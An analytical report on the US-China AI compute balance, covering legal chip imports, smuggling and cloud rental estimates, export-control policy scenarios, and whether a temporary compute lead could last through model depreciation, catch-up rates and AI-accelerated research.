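In 2024, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them H20s, while Huawei made about 200,000, according to Epoch AI. China imported nearly $18 billion of H20s before the United States required a licence in April 2025, but they added only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at over $80,000 each. The buyers were paying mainly for the H20's fast memory and Nvidia's software, so counting in H100-equivalents understates what the chips were worth to them.

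The January 2026 rule could have brought in much more compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the rule allowed up to a million chips, mostly H200s, or about four times as much compute as China could make that year. This implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, far below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for Huawei alone, probably because IFP left out chips with foreign parts and expected China to make fewer chips without HBM. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

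Hardly any of these chips had reached mainland China by November. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered by then. The 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval have about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei's entire 2026 output. The Chinese government could substantially increase the country's supply by letting them in.

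### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first estimate starts with reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it, assuming that authorities and journalists have detected about a quarter of all smuggling. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

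The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With its figures for 2025 included, the method gives a total of about 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI's detection rate is little more than an informed guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 10%, the first method's estimate would be 2.5 times as high. The estimate could also be too high. About 40% of the compute in the reported cases comes from 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it audited Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, without giving a number, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling.

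Trade statistics are a useful check because they can reflect smuggling that authorities never caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price of the servers in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents on this route alone.

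Smuggling seems to have grown since then. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the gap in public trade records at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Servers arriving in China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers. Some of the gap must still be ordinary servers, and it doesn't include smuggling by other routes.

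Nanos and colleagues also say, based on their own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips are in China. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent typical of OpenAI's data centres, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by late 2026. This is plausible if smuggling continued at or somewhat above its 2025 pace, which Epoch AI put at about 480,000 a year.

### Rented chips

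Renting is even harder to trace, because the chips never enter China. Megaspeed, for example, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency had begun to map such arrangements after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

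ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies would rent about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, says the true amount is unknown, but calculates that renting 3% of American compute through the cloud would add over 60% to China's compute, because China owns less than 5% as much compute as the United States.

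Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, but both sources are now at risk. All these estimates predate the November 2026 rule on remote access. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has since told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

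### How the estimates fit together

Published figures for China's position in AI chips range from 1% to 18%, depending on what they measure, but most are consistent with one another. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

| China's compute at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Imported legally or made in China | About 1.2 million | 6% |
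| Smuggled | About 0.7 million | 3% |
| Total in China | About 1.9 million | 9% |

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world's compute, but this figure is low because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. That estimate, which uses customs records and includes chips made in China, is close to the 9% in the table. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, because so many of its chips are slow, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

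The same source also reports that the United States had about 75% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or 15 million H100-equivalents, which was eight times as much as China had within its borders. If Chinese companies were also renting half a million H100-equivalents abroad, the gap would be about six times. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and puts the current gap at about six to seven times. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all, which roughly matches the table's figure plus a million rented ones.

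The 26-fold gap between Huawei and Nvidia is so much larger because it compares two companies' new output and leaves out everything China gets from abroad. In a similar comparison of whole countries, IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China if it banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any.

A complete cut-off would push the ratio of US to Chinese installed compute from about 7 towards about 30, because a country's installed compute eventually reflects how much it adds each year. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and Chinese companies have 10, including 3 rented abroad. All foreign supply then stops, including the rentals, and each year the United States adds 75 units while Chinese factories add 2.5.

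| American compute as a multiple of China's | 10% of chips retired each year | 30% retired each year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off | 7 | 7 |
| One year later | 16 | 17 |
| Three years later | 21 | 24 |
| Eventually | 30 | 30 |

The loss of rented chips widens the gap immediately, and the gap keeps growing as China's imported chips become a smaller part of the total. Shorter chip lifetimes make the gap grow faster, contrary to the erosion argument.

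### Two policies and two rates of Chinese growth

Rhodium Group estimated how the installed gap would change under two American policies. The looser one lets Chinese companies rent chips through the large American cloud companies. The stricter one blocks remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The estimated gap by 2030 depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
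|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

If policy has no effect on Chinese production, stricter enforcement leaves a wider gap whether that production grows quickly or slowly. But critics of the controls expect stricter enforcement to make Chinese production grow faster. If they are entirely right, and production grows quickly under the stricter policy and slowly under the looser one, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under both. The stricter policy would keep China further behind until then, but China would enter the 2030s with a much bigger chip industry of its own.

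The fast-growth case looks hard to achieve, based on Epoch AI's figures. Even in Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 is only about a seventh of Nvidia's in 2028. The gap in installed compute could shrink to fivefold only if other Chinese designers added a great deal of output or American purchases grew slowly.

### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that tighter controls speed up China's move to self-reliance and that the United States should instead keep China dependent on American chips. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, but the argument is still worth considering seriously.

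The controls guarantee customers for Chinese chip designers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's protected home market and vast production capacity as advantages. High demand lets companies cut costs, pay for research and justify larger factories. In Rhodium Group's view, no single Western market could provide as much demand.

Those customers also find faults in Huawei's software, which helps the company improve it faster. Epoch AI adds that Chinese developers might tell Huawei more about their models than American developers tell Nvidia, because many of them publish their work anyway. Huawei could use that knowledge to design better chips.

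Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that Huawei may not need to match Nvidia's individual chips if it can connect more of them, and that Western analysts pay too much attention to single chips. Huawei already sells a system that joins 384 chips with very fast connections, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. However, any two chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's larger system have to share connections that can become congested. Better systems can help developers get more of each chip's rated speed in practice, but they don't increase the number of chips.

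Huawei's recent growth fits Huang's account. The company made about 200,000 AI chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, the year Washington interrupted sales of the H20. But many of the 2025 chips contained processors from TSMC and memory from Korea. The growth shows that Huawei can sell a lot of chips when it has the parts, but it is weaker evidence of how fast China can make those parts.

Export controls could backfire in the long run even if they work at first. Suppose China would make 1 million H100-equivalents a year and import 3 million under free trade. A ban on imports would cut its annual supply to a quarter of that total. If domestic output then grew by 50% a year relative to what the free-trade total would have been, China's annual supply would pass the free-trade level after about three and a half years. At 10% a year, this would take more than 14 years.

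The argument therefore depends on how much faster Chinese production grows because of the controls. Extra demand doesn't raise output much when producers can't get enough HBM or good lithography machines. Huawei already has more willing customers than chips, so for now the controls reduce China's supply more than they increase Huawei's production. Money from customers is also limited. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, although state support makes up part of the difference.

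Beijing's own limits on H200 imports also weaken Huang's case, because they show that it is determined to protect domestic suppliers even when Washington allows sales. Beijing might be less determined if it had never faced US controls, but relaxing those controls now is unlikely to make China as dependent on Nvidia as it was in 2024.

This answer is weakest for memory. Chinese companies can make HBM without EUV machines, and if CXMT meets its targets, its capacity will have grown 20-fold in three years. The American restrictions on HBM gave CXMT a reason to expand quickly, and high memory prices have provided the money to do so. Chinese demand for memory is probably leading to new supply, which fits Huang's argument.

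Huawei can also avoid part of the HBM shortage, since half its 2026 chips don't use HBM. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's published plans don't include more such chips, but plans can change, and new algorithms could reduce the need for HBM. If SMIC made 20 million dies a year for these chips, with two dies per chip and each chip equivalent to half an H100, Huawei would add 5 million H100-equivalents a year. That is five times Epoch AI's main projection for 2028, but only about 5% of Nvidia's expected output.

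## Whether a temporary compute lead has lasting effects

A country that leads in compute for two or three years may gain advantages that outlast its chips. Its developers could use their best models to build the next ones, spend their revenue on more chips, and keep customers who first came for the better product. But rivals can often match an older model cheaply, especially if they can learn from published methods, build on openly released models, or train on the outputs of the leader's models.

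### How fast customers leave

A trained model loses value when better models appear, even though it doesn't wear out. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this loss with weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of code. They tracked 62 model versions that, at release, were among the most capable 10% on sale. After a launch period, the median version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue in 12 weeks and 96% in a year.

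When a model lost share on OpenRouter, newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of it. So most customers there don't stay with a developer out of habit, though this depends on what they use the model for. One leading model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, while its share of role-play took seven months to halve and its share of translation didn't fall at all. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies that have tested a model in their own systems to move more slowly.

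A version of an AI model that is no longer updated loses market share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by how fast rivals improve. If rivals improved half as fast, the version would keep its customers twice as long. Export controls could slow Chinese rivals, but many rivals are American, and the United States loses nothing when a customer moves from Anthropic to OpenAI.

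A model version's revenue falls more slowly than its market share because the market is growing so fast. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned only about 8% less than at the start. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. American developers also earn far more from AI than Chinese ones, which helps them pay for the next generation of chips. Of the three routes from a temporary lead to a lasting one, the evidence is clearest for revenue, but this route depends on releasing better models every few months.

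Developers also carry some capability from one version to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses 39% to 50% of its value each year, so 12% to 22% would remain after three years. It lasts much longer than a single version but loses value faster than AI chips leave service.

### How soon a rival can match a model

The cost of getting a given score from an AI model has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

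The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competition forces prices down. Part of the early fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

These are the costs of running a model, but a rival that wants its own model also has to train one. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold annual fall, using the most efficient model to reach each level. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that a few unusually wasteful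 models, such as Grok 3, drive this result. That makes it a poor measure of general progress, but a latecomer can still catch up quickly to a model that used compute wastefully.

These rates can turn a compute gap into a time lag. Suppose the leader trains a model with R times as much compute as its rival can use. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of a each year, and the rival's own compute grows by a factor of h, the rival can match the model after

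T = ln(R)/ln(a × h) years

| Compute gap | Needs fall 6-fold, rival's compute is flat | Needs fall 6-fold, rival's compute grows 2.5-fold | Needs fall 16-fold, rival's compute is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 13 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 30-fold | 23 months | 15 months | 15 months |

The United States now has about seven times as much compute as China, and a complete cut-off of foreign chips would widen the gap to roughly 30-fold. On this calculation, that would put Chinese models only another six to ten months behind. The lag would last only as long as the compute gap did.

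### Published methods, open models and copied answers

The formula assumes that the rival learns better training methods as soon as anyone does. This was realistic in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Leading developers are now more secretive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

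Even when a method is published, a rival with few chips may benefit less from it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer's advantage over the networks it replaced grows as developers use more compute.

Openly released models spread capability more directly, because anyone can download their parameters and continue training them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's AI industry as heavily "open-weight", so one Chinese company can often start from another's finished model. Open models also compete for the leader's customers. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks people exaggerate this threat, because the leading companies' models are also becoming much cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

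A rival can also send a leading model many questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Distillation can save a latecomer a lot of experimentation, but it can't copy a model that the leader keeps to itself.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models scored 6% below American models in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was 9% in May and averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is state-owned and has a reason to report good news, but Bloomberg's figures also show the gap narrowing.

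These percentages are hard to convert into months because scores bunch together near the top of a test with a maximum score of 100. If the best American score rose from 80 to 96 while the best Chinese score rose from 68 to 93, the gap would shrink from 15% to 3%, even if Chinese developers were still as many months behind as before.

Public scores also exclude models that companies use only internally. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased models on its own index, which combines many tests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the newest scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic's internal models had improved by 10.5 points between August and November, so the difference equals about two months of progress at that pace. Chinese companies may have better unreleased models too, but a comparison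 of public models can easily understate the American lead by a couple of months.

### What leading developers use compute for

Better algorithms may now contribute more to AI progress than larger training runs do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's internal measurements of its models since 2023. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable available at the time.

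A training run of that size would take 100 days on less than 2% of the AI compute China had at the end of 2025, so a Chinese company with good enough methods could carry one out.

Finding those methods takes much more compute than the final run. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, which can improve the model a great deal without a better starting point. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 after the first stage of training, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 scored 137 (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)).

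The American compute lead probably helps mainly by letting companies test more ideas and serve more customers. A rival can make up for some of this by copying the ideas that worked.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If better models help researchers build the next ones faster, the leader's advantage could grow instead of fading. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 looking for this effect at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

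The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the test results, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the compute used for experiments explains a good deal of it. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and after allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The argument uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

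progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%. A team with the same labour but a seventh of the compute progresses 42% as fast, before counting anything it can copy.

Under this formula, automating research would make compute more important. AI researchers run on chips, so if they did all the work, both L and C would depend on how many chips a country had. A country with a seventh of the compute and equally good models would then do its own research a seventh as fast. China's many skilled engineers would help it much less than they do now.

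Limited compute could also stop research from speeding up indefinitely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, which rules out runaway progress from software alone. Under that assumption, though, the country with more compute would still progress faster.

### What two or three years would be worth

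Rhodium Group identifies whether a temporary compute lead has lasting effects as the central disagreement behind the current debate over export controls. People on both sides talk about "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. In its full form, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group thinks this isn't yet possible but may be close.

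Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think full AI self-improvement could give the front-runner a decisive lead. They believe such self-improvement may be only months away, so the United States has little time to use its compute advantage. Jensen Huang and others who favour looser controls see self-improvement as a normal step in AI development, with gradual effects.

A rival that stays the same number of months behind can still fall further behind in total progress if the leader's pace accelerates. Suppose a rival is always six months behind, and the leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. If the leader's pace stays the same, the rival remains one year's worth of progress behind, measured at the old pace. If the pace doubles every six months and the rival follows the same path, the gap grows to four years' worth after one year and 16 after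 two, although the rival still reaches each level only six months late.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR's findings show roughly one doubling, with wide uncertainty, and a second could be much harder. They don't show that the acceleration will compound, but they make the possibility serious enough that it would be a mistake to plan only for gradual effects.

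If the effects are gradual, a lead of two or three years matters mainly for what the leader does while it lasts, such as building better military systems or earning more revenue. Rivals would match most of the leader's models within a year or two. Tight controls could then do more harm than good if they also left China with a much stronger chip industry in the 2030s, as Huang expects.

If self-improvement is rapid, a temporary compute lead could matter far more, but only if the lead coincides with it. A three-year lead that ended just before full self-improvement would matter little, while even a one-year lead during it might be decisive.

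A lead also gives the leader time to be careful. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on safety and on protecting its models from theft, according to 机器之心. A six-week delay would use up most of a two-month lead but only about a ninth of a one-year lead. Anthropic and its allies therefore argue that American developers can risk slowing down only if controls also slow China. Theft could make the length of the lead irrelevant, since a rival that stole a model's parameters would have that model immediately.

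Chip lifetimes matter little if AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly. With 20% of chips retired each year, about two-thirds of today's chips would still be in use after two years, so most of the leader's current stock would last through the decisive period. If AI improves gradually instead, the competition would continue through several generations of chips, and the leader would have to buy more and better chips than its rival in each generation.
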